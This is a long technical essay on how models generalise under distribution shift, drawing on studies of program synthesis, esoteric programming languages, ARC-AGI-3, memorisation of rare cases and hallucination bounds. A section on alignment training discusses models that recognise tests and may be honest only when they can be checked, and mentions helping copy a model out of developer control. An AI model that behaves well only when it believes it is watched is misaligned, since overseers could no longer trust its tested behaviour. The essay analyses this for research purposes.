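In this example, a model's accuracy on shifted data rises with its accuracy on familiar data. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has 78% on shifted data, one with 95% has 87%, and one with 99% has 97%. If this relationship held for X-rays, the hospital could improve its classifier's accuracy on images from across town just by collecting more of its own.

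A line can fit models with a wide range of accuracies very well and still be useless for choosing between two models whose accuracies on familiar images differ by a tenth of a point. A good fit therefore need not contradict the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that 50 copies of one network had almost the same accuracy on familiar images but differed on distorted ones.

For some shifts, there was no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, a collection of breast-tissue images, the task is to detect tumours in samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

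Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relation can even reverse on the same images. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each with ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among models that shared a starting network, more passes tended to raise accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lower it on the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another. It disappeared when they plotted models from all ten starting networks together and kept only those with ten passes. They argue that earlier studies missed such reversals by comparing too narrow a selection of models.

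Teney and colleagues found reversals in four of five further datasets. One of these datasets is artificial, with pictures of birds whose usual backgrounds are swapped between training and test. In another, a model sorts abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, and the training and test papers come from different periods. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common reversals are.

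Spurious features explain how a reversal can happen. In the disease severity example, more patients from the hospital with $\beta=10$ only bring the model closer to a predictor that fails at some other hospitals. A larger sample covers more of the support, but still unevenly. If a condition appears in one X-ray in 10,000, increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million X-rays raises the expected number of examples from one to 100, but they still make up only 0.01% of the terms in the average loss that ERM minimises.

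Changing the sources of the data can have a larger effect than adding more from the same source. Teney and colleagues report that Fang and colleagues (2022) traced the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to the distribution of its training data and not to its quantity. This supports the view that large models benefit from coverage. But data from other sources don't always help. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy for wildlife models, but not for models trained on CIFAR-10 or satellite images.

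### Programs at a known distance from the training data

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, built a task in which they know every training example. They listed about 7 million arithmetic programs with one input $x$ and at most six operations, such as $\sin(x)+x\times x$. A transformer receives 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden program and has to write a program that reproduces all of them.

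The distance between two programs was measured both syntactically, by comparing the structure of their code, and semantically, by comparing the shapes of the curves they draw. For example, $x$ and $x+x$ differ in structure, but their semantic distance is zero because both draw a straight line and the semantic measure is unaffected by scale.

In the first experiment, on density shift, Voigt and colleagues drew three training sets of a million programs each from the same collection. One spread its examples evenly over structures, one over behaviours, and one over both. They drew test sets in the same three ways. The table gives the percentage of test programs that the model got right on its first attempt.

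| Training set spread over | Test: both | Test: behaviours | Test: structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Behaviours | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Both | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

Voigt and colleagues report that variety raised the score from about 10% to about 19%, but the lower figure comes from the weaker alternative, the model trained on behaviours and tested elsewhere. On the behaviours test, the gain over the model trained on structures was smaller, from 13.2% to 18.9%. All three training sets were the same size, so the gains came from variety rather than quantity. However, the model trained on behaviours did 11.6 points better on the behaviours test than the model trained on varied data. A developer who knows where a model will be used may therefore do better with narrower data.

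In the second experiment, on support shift, Voigt and colleagues trained models only on programs from the central 80% of each space, then tested them on new programs from the centre and from the outer 20%. First-attempt success was 13.1% in both regions of the behaviour space, but in the structure space it fell from 18.8% in the centre to 13.0% in the outer region. The paper reports this drop of 5.8 percentage points as a relative drop of "over 30%". With ten attempts per program, success fell from 41.6% to 30.5%.

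The results support both readings. A model can often write a program for a curve whose shape it has never seen, as long as the program has a familiar structure, and in one sense this is generalisation beyond the data. It does worse when the structure is new, but it does not fail completely. The outer programs may also be harder for any model, perhaps because they are longer. Testing a model trained on the outer programs would show how much of the drop is due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

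Distance from the training set also mattered for individual programs. When Voigt and colleagues tested models outside their training distribution, the programs the models solved were on average closer to a training example than those they failed to solve. They describe this success as a fuzzy form of retrieval, in which the model fills in between training examples, though they say only that success may depend at least partly on proximity.

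Larger models did better everywhere, but success rose only with the logarithm of training computation. If a tenfold increase in computation adds two percentage points, for example, adding six points takes a thousandfold increase. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened as the models grew.

These were very small models, with two to eight layers, trained on a single graphics processor. They wrote their answers directly, whereas current language models usually work through a problem in intermediate steps first. Voigt and colleagues did not test whether doing so would change the results. A logarithmic trend over this range of sizes is also not good evidence about models many thousands of times larger. In Li and Webb's word-pattern experiments, for example, the general rule took over quite suddenly as the vocabulary grew.

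### Programming languages that few people use

Commercial models are large enough to test the question, but researchers have to guess what their training data contain. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses programming languages invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands that operate on a strip of memory cells, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

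Five leading models attempted the same 80 problems in each language, with the language's documentation in the prompt. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the highest score in any of the unusual languages was 11.2%, even when a model received feedback on its failed program and could try again up to five times. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

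These results seemed to support the coverage reading strongly, but a later experiment changed the picture. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models work as agents. The agents could save files, run code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. Both experiments included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, with these results:

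| Language | Projects on GitHub | Solved with the best prompting method (%) | Solved as an agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 |

Additional training data can't explain the difference between the last two columns, because both are for the same model. Scarcity alone doesn't explain the prompting scores either, since the model did better in Befunge-98 than in Whitespace and Brainfuck, even though those two have more projects. These languages are also difficult by design, so the gap between them and Python doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone.

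Not all agents did so well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% over the four languages, its smaller Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. Yet all six agents in the experiment scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real problems from popular Python projects. Scores on familiar work were therefore poor predictors of how much the agents would differ on unfamiliar languages. In an earlier result on EsoLang-Bench's website, OpenAI's Codex scored 13.8% on Brainfuck.

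The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to produce Brainfuck code rather than write the unfamiliar language themselves. They tested the output and reused the parts that worked. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed all the tests. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64.

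Explaining the method to weaker agents barely helped them. With written advice, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems, the same as before. With a small library of Python tools for building such generators, it solved 64. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library.

One can describe this success as coverage, because the agents turned an unfamiliar task into a Python task, for which they had plenty of training data. But they had to find the conversion themselves and make it work under rules they had rarely seen, which the weaker agents could not do. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages lie outside the training distribution, and Brainfuck, with 2,028 public projects, is almost certainly in a sparse region of it.

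Unlike the learner in the two-worlds argument, the agents also received new data from the distribution in which they had to work, because they could run programs and see what the language actually does. Their success is therefore compatible with the claim that training data alone cannot determine the right answer outside the training distribution.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles tasks it has not seen before. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a measure of generalisation from a few examples. The first two versions are visual puzzles with a hidden rule. The third, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

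According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level that a system solves, it receives

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right),$$

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs ten times as many actions as this player gets 1% for the level. A low score can therefore mean that a system solved few levels or that it solved them slowly.

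When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The highest score The Decoder lists is 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Three months after GPT-5.5 came out, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the newsletter writer Alberto. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

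The last figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, and this one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Changing the harness alone raised Astra's score by 37 points, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* also attributes a large gain to settings. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from how models kept track of a long game rather than from an inability to learn its rules.

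The argument that Astra generalised is based on how it played. It was scored on a semi-private set of games, separate from the public demonstration games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it was not just trying everything. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model a step change both in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so.

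A developer who knows the format of a test could also raise a model's score by training it on thousands of similar games, without ever seeing the hidden ones. The model would then face new games but a familiar kind of task. The results across the series are consistent with such training, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on the first two versions but only 7.8% on the third. If the first two had measured a general ability to learn new tasks, we would expect more of it to carry over, though the change in scoring and problems with the harnesses account for some of the difference.

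A model that does well on one game can fail on another. The Decoder reports that in one experiment, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

Games released after a model's knowledge cutoff are not a clean test either. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a random challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and people had written about the original for years, so the training data may have covered much of what the model needed.

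Astra's result is probably due to both generalisation and training on similar tasks. Each hidden game has its own rules, and a model that works them out in fewer moves than most people is doing more than recalling an example. But the score doesn't show how far this ability extends beyond small games with clear goals. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus considers Astra a genuine advance, and writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust its symbolic models of the games are. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that ARC Prize itself calls the test limited and its environments closed. A better test would be a completely different kind of task that nobody has had time to train a model on. If Astra did well on its first attempt, it would be much harder to attribute its success to training data that covers similar tasks.

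As with the programming languages, the player gets new information at every move. A wrong guess about the rules of a game soon leads to a wrong prediction, which the player can notice and correct. Many decisions, including some of those developers care about most, provide no such feedback.

### Can training data cover a high-dimensional space?

Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Much of it uses everyday chatbot requests, but the worst outcomes would come from rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to help someone copy the model out of its developer's control. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, proposes adding such decisions to the training data. Developers would generate many scenarios around each decision and vary the details that should not matter.

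The essay's example is a network that recognises forks. If it was trained on forks with three and five prongs, a fork with four is new but lies between known examples. A fork with six prongs lies outside the known examples in one respect. A wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several respects at once. The essay argues that training a chatbot and hoping its good behaviour will carry over to running the world is a leap of this last kind. Even a small share of broader examples would give the developers some direct evidence about decisions that otherwise depend entirely on the model's inductive bias.

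One reader objected that the space of possible inputs is too large to cover. If training examples fill a cube in $d$ dimensions, doubling its width in every direction at the same density takes $2^d$ times as many examples. That is eight times as many in three dimensions, more than a million times as many in 20, and about $10^{30}$ times as many in 100. Adding a small share of unusual scenarios would then leave almost all of the new region empty.

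The calculation assumes that every dimension matters. If the right decision depends on only a few features, developers need to cover only the combinations of those features, and the sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues allows all the others to change freely. The essay similarly argues that the relevant dimensions are abstract ones, such as harmlessness or following instructions. The experiments of Voigt and colleagues partly support this, because their models coped with new behaviours when the building blocks were familiar. But Voigt and colleagues could list every program and choose an even spread, and the essay concedes that nobody knows how to describe the corresponding space for a language model.

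The reply also shows that "coverage" and "generalisation" are less distinct than the two readings suggest. Almost every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data, so the data can cover it only by including examples that resemble it in the features that matter. A model needs the right inductive bias to treat those features as the important ones. For Voigt and colleagues' models, a program with a new behaviour but a familiar structure was covered in this sense, even though it lay outside the support when measured by semantic distance.

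Another reader said that, as they understood it, Anthropic had already tried something very similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. The author agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired. A model that learns to behave well in scenarios that look like tests may not behave well in a real emergency. The author suggested training on more varied contexts, but was unsure how much this would help.

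The essay also gives an example in which the relevant feature is hard to isolate. A model trained to be honest might learn to be honest in all cases, or only when someone can tell whether it is. Developers can reward honest answers only where they can check them, so both rules receive the same reward in training, however many examples there are. To separate the two rules, developers would need cases in which they can check the model's answer but the model believes that nobody can. A model that recognises tests would detect many of these cases.

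## How much can be learned about a region with few examples?

Even if developers add rare, high-stakes decisions to the training data, as the essay on alignment training proposes, there will be few examples of each kind. The same is true of most rare conditions in the hospital's archive. These cases lie in sparse regions of the training distribution's support, where enough examples can in principle determine the right answer.

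### Why a sparse region differs from an empty one

For a yes-or-no question, the classifier with the lowest possible error rate answers yes (1) wherever yes is at least as likely as no:

$$h^*(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(y=1\mid x)\ge \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This formula contains $P(y \mid x)$ but not $P(x)$, so the best answer to an image doesn't depend on how common the image is. If a density shift leaves the rule and the support unchanged, the same classifier is best in training and in use. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) therefore measures a classifier by its excess error, its error rate in use minus that of $h^*$.

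Two obstacles remain. One is that the model may be unable to represent the best classifier or, for numerical answers, the best predictor. Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model has to be a straight line. The line with the lowest squared error is $x-\frac16$, which predicts 0.83 at $x=1$, where the correct answer is 1. If nearly all inputs in use are close to 1, the best line is close to $2x-1$. More training data will not move the model towards that line, because ERM gives more weight to regions where training inputs are common. A model that can represent $x^2$ would avoid this trade-off between regions.

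The other obstacle is the size of the sample. A region with probability $p$ receives $np$ of $n$ independent examples on average, and receives none with probability

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

In a million X-rays, a condition that affects one patient in 100,000 appears in 10 of them on average, and the chance that it appears in none is about 1 in 22,000. For a condition that affects one patient in a million, the average is one example and the chance of none is 37%.

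Medicine has many rare conditions. If 1,000 conditions each affect one patient in a million, then about 368 of them will be missing from a million X-rays, about 368 will appear exactly once, and about 264 will appear more than once. A 95% chance of having at least one example of a particular condition requires about three million X-rays, and a 95% chance of having at least one example of all 1,000 requires about ten million.

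### How the required number of examples grows

A theorem by Aaronson and colleagues gives a number of examples that is sufficient under a density shift. It uses the weight ratio, which compares how likely a set of inputs $E$ is in training and in use. For a tolerated error rate $\varepsilon$, the weight ratio is the smallest value of this comparison over all sets that have a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ in use:

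$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\inf_{E:\,P_{\text{use}}(E)\ge\varepsilon}\frac{P_{\text{train}}(E)}{P_{\text{use}}(E)}.$$

As in their theorem on sparse rules, $d$ is the VC dimension of the candidate rules and $C$ is a constant. If the correct rule is one of the candidates and is the same in training and in use, then

$$m\ge\frac{C\,d}{\varepsilon\,\rho(\varepsilon)}\log\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon\,\rho(\varepsilon)}$$

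training examples are enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits all of them has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ in use.

The proof concerns a rule that errs on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs in use. By the definition of the weight ratio, the inputs it gets wrong have probability at least $\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon)$ in training. The standard theorem for a single distribution, with $\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon)$ in place of $\varepsilon$, shows that a sample of this size would very probably include an input that the rule gets wrong.

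Suppose that bedside images make up 0.1% of the hospital's archive and 50% of the images in use, and that nothing else changes. The weight ratio is then $0.001/0.5=1/500$, so the first factor of the bound grows 500-fold. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the logarithm also rises, from 7.6 to 13.8, so the whole bound grows about 900-fold.

An error rate of 5% in use allows the classifier to err on 10% of bedside images if it makes no other mistakes. Learning a rule to within 10% takes about half as many examples as learning it to within 5%, but only one archive image in 1,000 is a bedside image, so the number of archive images needed rises by a factor of about 1,000/2, or 500.

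If bedside images made up only 0.001% of the archive, the weight ratio would be 1/50,000. As their share approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. At zero, the archive contains no bedside images, and the theorem gives no guarantee however large the archive is.

The guarantee also depends on the tolerance. Suppose newborns make up 1% of patients in use but are absent from the archive. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, any set of inputs that makes up at least 5% of use must consist mostly of adults, so the weight ratio is about 0.81 and the bound is only slightly larger than usual. But a classifier that is wrong about every newborn can still meet this guarantee. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% or less, the newborns alone are a large enough set, so the weight ratio is zero and there is no guarantee.

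The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer may be enough. Aaronson and colleagues also note that modern networks typically have a VC dimension far too large for such theorems to explain their success, even without a shift. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for calculating how many X-rays a hospital should collect.

### When neighbouring data help

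A hospital may also learn about a rare group from patients outside that group. How much it can learn depends on what the groups have in common.

Suppose that blood pressure depends on the dose of a drug along a straight line, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A straight line is then a correctly specified parametric model, meaning a model with a fixed number of adjustable parameters that can represent the true rule exactly. If the doses in $n$ records have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the fitted line's prediction at dose $x_0$ has variance

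$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{s^2}\right).$$

At a dose five standard deviations from the mean, the variance of the fitted line's estimate is $26\sigma^2/n$. With 10,000 records, the standard error is about $0.05\sigma$, even if almost nobody received that dose. Averaging the results of ten patients who did receive it would give a standard error of $0.32\sigma$. The line does better because every patient helps estimate its two parameters, but it loses this advantage if the true relation bends at high doses.

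Often the hospital can assume only that similar inputs have similar answers. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, compared the two kinds of assumption for predicting a number, when no input is more than $B$ times as likely in use as in training. They used kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error on the training data plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how rough the fitted function is. Apart from constants, its mean squared error in use is at most

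$$\sigma^2\,\frac{B D\log n}{n}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\left(\sigma^2\,\frac{B\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+1}}.$$

The first expression applies to models with $D$ parameters, such as linear and polynomial regression. The second applies to a much richer class of functions, where a larger $\alpha$ means smoother functions. Ma and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on these rates by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

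In both expressions, a density ratio of $B$ has roughly the same effect as dividing the sample size by $B$. With $B=500$, a million training examples are about as useful as 2,000 examples from the distribution in use. The table shows the squared errors for a million examples and $\sigma^2=1$, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Assumption | No shift | Density ratio up to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter model | 0.000002 | 0.001 |
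| Smooth function, $\alpha=1$ | 0.0001 | 0.006 |

The two-parameter model has the smaller error in both columns. Its error still grows 500-fold in the worst case, because one parameter may matter only for rare inputs. For example, a model might have one parameter for images in general and another that corrects for the portable machine. Only bedside images help estimate the correction, so a million other images don't improve it.

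The best value of $\lambda$ for smooth functions falls as $B$ rises. With $\alpha=1$ and $B=500$, it is about an eighth of its value without a shift, so a developer who expects rare inputs to become common should let the model follow the training data more closely. Ma and colleagues also studied ERM restricted to functions no rougher than the true one, which is optimal when there is no shift. If $B$ grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, the worst-case error of this method never falls below a fixed level, while the error of kernel ridge regression continues to fall. They attribute the failure to ERM choosing the function that is closest under the training distribution, which may be far from the closest one in use.

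Kpotufe and Martinet studied classification, and allowed the density ratio to be unbounded. They assume that $P(y=1\mid x)$ changes smoothly with $x$, and compare the two distributions on small balls around the inputs in use. The transfer exponent $\gamma$ is the smallest number for which some constant $c>0$ satisfies

$$P_{\text{train}}(\text{ball of radius } r)\ \ge\ c\,r^{\gamma}\,P_{\text{use}}(\text{ball of radius } r)$$

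for every such ball, with $r$ measured as a fraction of the size of the whole input space. If the density ratio is bounded, $\gamma$ is zero. It is infinite if part of the support in use lies outside the training support. In between, the training density may fall to zero at a point, in proportion to the distance from that point raised to the power $\gamma$.

Their results show how many labelled examples from the distribution in use would be worth as much as $n$ training examples. For a single input feature, the simplest kind of smoothness and inputs spread fairly evenly in use, the answer is about $n^{3/(3+\gamma)}$, apart from constants:

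| Transfer exponent $\gamma$ | Worth of a million training examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| Infinite | 1 |

No learning method can do better than these rates in the worst case, even if it knows both input distributions exactly. Unlabelled images from the new setting therefore don't improve these rates.

Smoothness is also a weak assumption when inputs have many dimensions, because even the nearest training example is usually far away. With 20 features and no knowledge of how often cases are close calls, halving the excess error takes about four million times as much data, even when $\gamma$ is zero.

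### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Neighbouring data help little if a rare group follows its own pattern. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, describes data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different bird species photographed from different angles. He assumes that a learner often cannot predict the answer for a subpopulation before seeing an example from it. The subpopulations' frequencies have a long tail, meaning that a few are common and a great many are rare.

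In Feldman's definition, a learning method memorises the label of a training example to the extent that the label's presence in the data is what makes the model get it right:

$$\text{mem}(i)=P\big(h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training on all the data}\big)-P\big(h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training without example } i\big).$$

Memorising a training example can improve predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. The gain depends on how common the subpopulation is. If its frequency is about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, further members are likely to turn up in use, but if it is far lower, the model will probably never be used on another. Both kinds of subpopulation can appear exactly once in the training data, and a single example isn't enough to tell which kind it came from.

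In an artificial distribution from Feldman's paper, half of the probability is divided among 5,000 groups with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 each, and the other half among 50 million groups with a frequency of 1 in 100 million each. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 1,840 of the more common groups and 5,000 of the rarer ones will appear exactly once. Memorising the 5,000 rarer groups would barely improve accuracy, but the 1,840 more common ones make up 18% of future inputs. A method that ignored every group seen once, and guessed at random between two answers for those groups, would add about nine percentage points to its error rate.

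Feldman proves a general version of this. If $\text{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any method can achieve with the same data, then

$$\text{expected error}\ \ge\ \text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of once-seen training examples the model gets wrong}],$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. He calculates it for a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long tails in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. In a yes-or-no task, a method that does no better than chance on these has an error rate about four points above the optimum of 8.5%.

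When examples are few, a correct label on a rare case can look like an error. Suppose that one X-ray in the archive shows a shadow that normally means pneumonia, but its label is "healthy". The radiologist may have made a mistake, or the patient may have a rare, harmless condition. One X-ray is not enough to tell which, though fifty would be. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training. A developer who deletes examples with suspicious labels may therefore delete the only record of a real condition.

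Feldman shows that, even when labels can be wrong, it is best to fit an example seen only once if its label is more likely to be correct than any other. The error added by not fitting it is proportional to the gap between the probability that its label is correct and the probability of the next most likely label. If a yes-or-no label is correct with probability 90%, the gap is 80 percentage points, and the added error is 80% of what it would be with perfect labels. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that when labels are often wrong, memorising the errors can make a model worse.

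The theory has some experimental support. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found memorised examples in several image collections, including ImageNet. Some were outliers or mislabelled, and others were unusual but correctly labelled. Removing the memorised examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

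Privacy research provides indirect evidence. Differentially private training limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, so it prevents the model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites an experiment in which this training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. Private models tend to err on outliers and unusual examples, as the theory predicts, but some of the drop in accuracy may come from the noise that private training adds.

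The argument holds only if little can be learned about a rare group from the others. If a single rule covers all the groups, as the straight line did for drug doses, a model can learn it from common cases and doesn't need to memorise the rare ones.

### False statements about facts seen once

Some facts follow no rule. A language model can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so if it has never read the date, it can only guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

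Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often language models hallucinate after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. They also assume that the training text contains no errors, that each example gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", and that test questions occur with the same frequencies as in training.

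The bound uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how often something entirely new will turn up. The estimate is the share of examples in the sample that are the only ones of their kind. Among the 1,000 rare conditions, the 368 seen once supply 368 of the million X-rays, so the estimate is 368 in a million. This matches the combined probability of the 368 conditions missing from the archive.

Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that give the answer to a question answered nowhere else in the data, and let $K$ be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

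$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing the model's total probability for answers whose model probability exceeds a threshold with the probability of those answers in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the text better.

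In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so they expect a hallucination rate of at least 20% on birthdays. The correction terms matter unless the dataset is very large. For birthdays, where $K$ is 364, the lower bound is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million, if $\delta$ is zero. The model may have memorised the facts that appear once, so the errors need not be about them. Those facts are used to estimate how many others are missing from the training data.

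A model can avoid hallucinating, despite the bound, by always answering "I don't know". It then makes no errors, but it has a large $\delta$ because it no longer imitates the text. The bound also does not apply to facts that appear many times. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, concluded that there is no statistical reason for models to invent article titles, since few titles seem to appear only once. *Innovation* (2026) adds further lower bounds.

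Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that can search for information can find missing facts, but when the search fails, the same scoring still rewards a guess.

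They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is correct with probability $q$ then has an expected score of

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A random guess at a birthday, which gains 1/365 of a point on average under ordinary scoring, would then lose almost nine.

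## Which training methods improve results on under-sampled groups?

A hospital with few bedside images can collect more, or it can change how training uses the ones it has. Most methods that change training give rare examples more influence. They differ in how the developer decides which examples need more influence and how much to give them.

### Weighting by the density ratio

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio at that input, here written $w(x)$:

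$$\hat R_w(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

For a fixed model, the expected value of this sum is the risk in use, provided that the rule stays the same and every input in use also occurs in training. In the epidemic from the first section, the 2% of archive images taken at the bedside get a weight of 25 and all others a weight of about 0.51. With the classifier's error rates of 40% and 5% on the two kinds, the weighted error rate is

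$$0.02\times25\times0.40+0.98\times0.51\times0.05\approx0.225,$$

which is the correct figure for the epidemic, although the hospital has no images from it.

The trouble is that 100 archive images contain only about two bedside images, and a mistake on either adds 25 percentage points to the estimate. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed how this instability depends on the weights. If no weight exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true risk of a fixed model satisfies

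$$R(f)\le\hat R_w(f)+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

In the example, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is about 12.8, so the last term is as large as it would be for an unweighted sample with about one-thirteenth as many images.

Weights can also be unbounded. Cortes and colleagues give the example of a single normally distributed feature with mean 0, whose standard deviation is 1 in training and 10 in use. A training example at 0 has a weight of 0.1, and one at 4 has a weight of about 275. Among 10,000 examples, the most extreme value is typically around 4, so a few such points largely determine which model training selects. In one of their classification experiments, the training data had 0.3 times the standard deviation of the data in use, and the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples, whereas learning succeeded with a ratio of 0.75.

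Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a cap of 5, the hospital's estimate for the epidemic would average 6.5% instead of 22.5%.

### Every distribution near the training one

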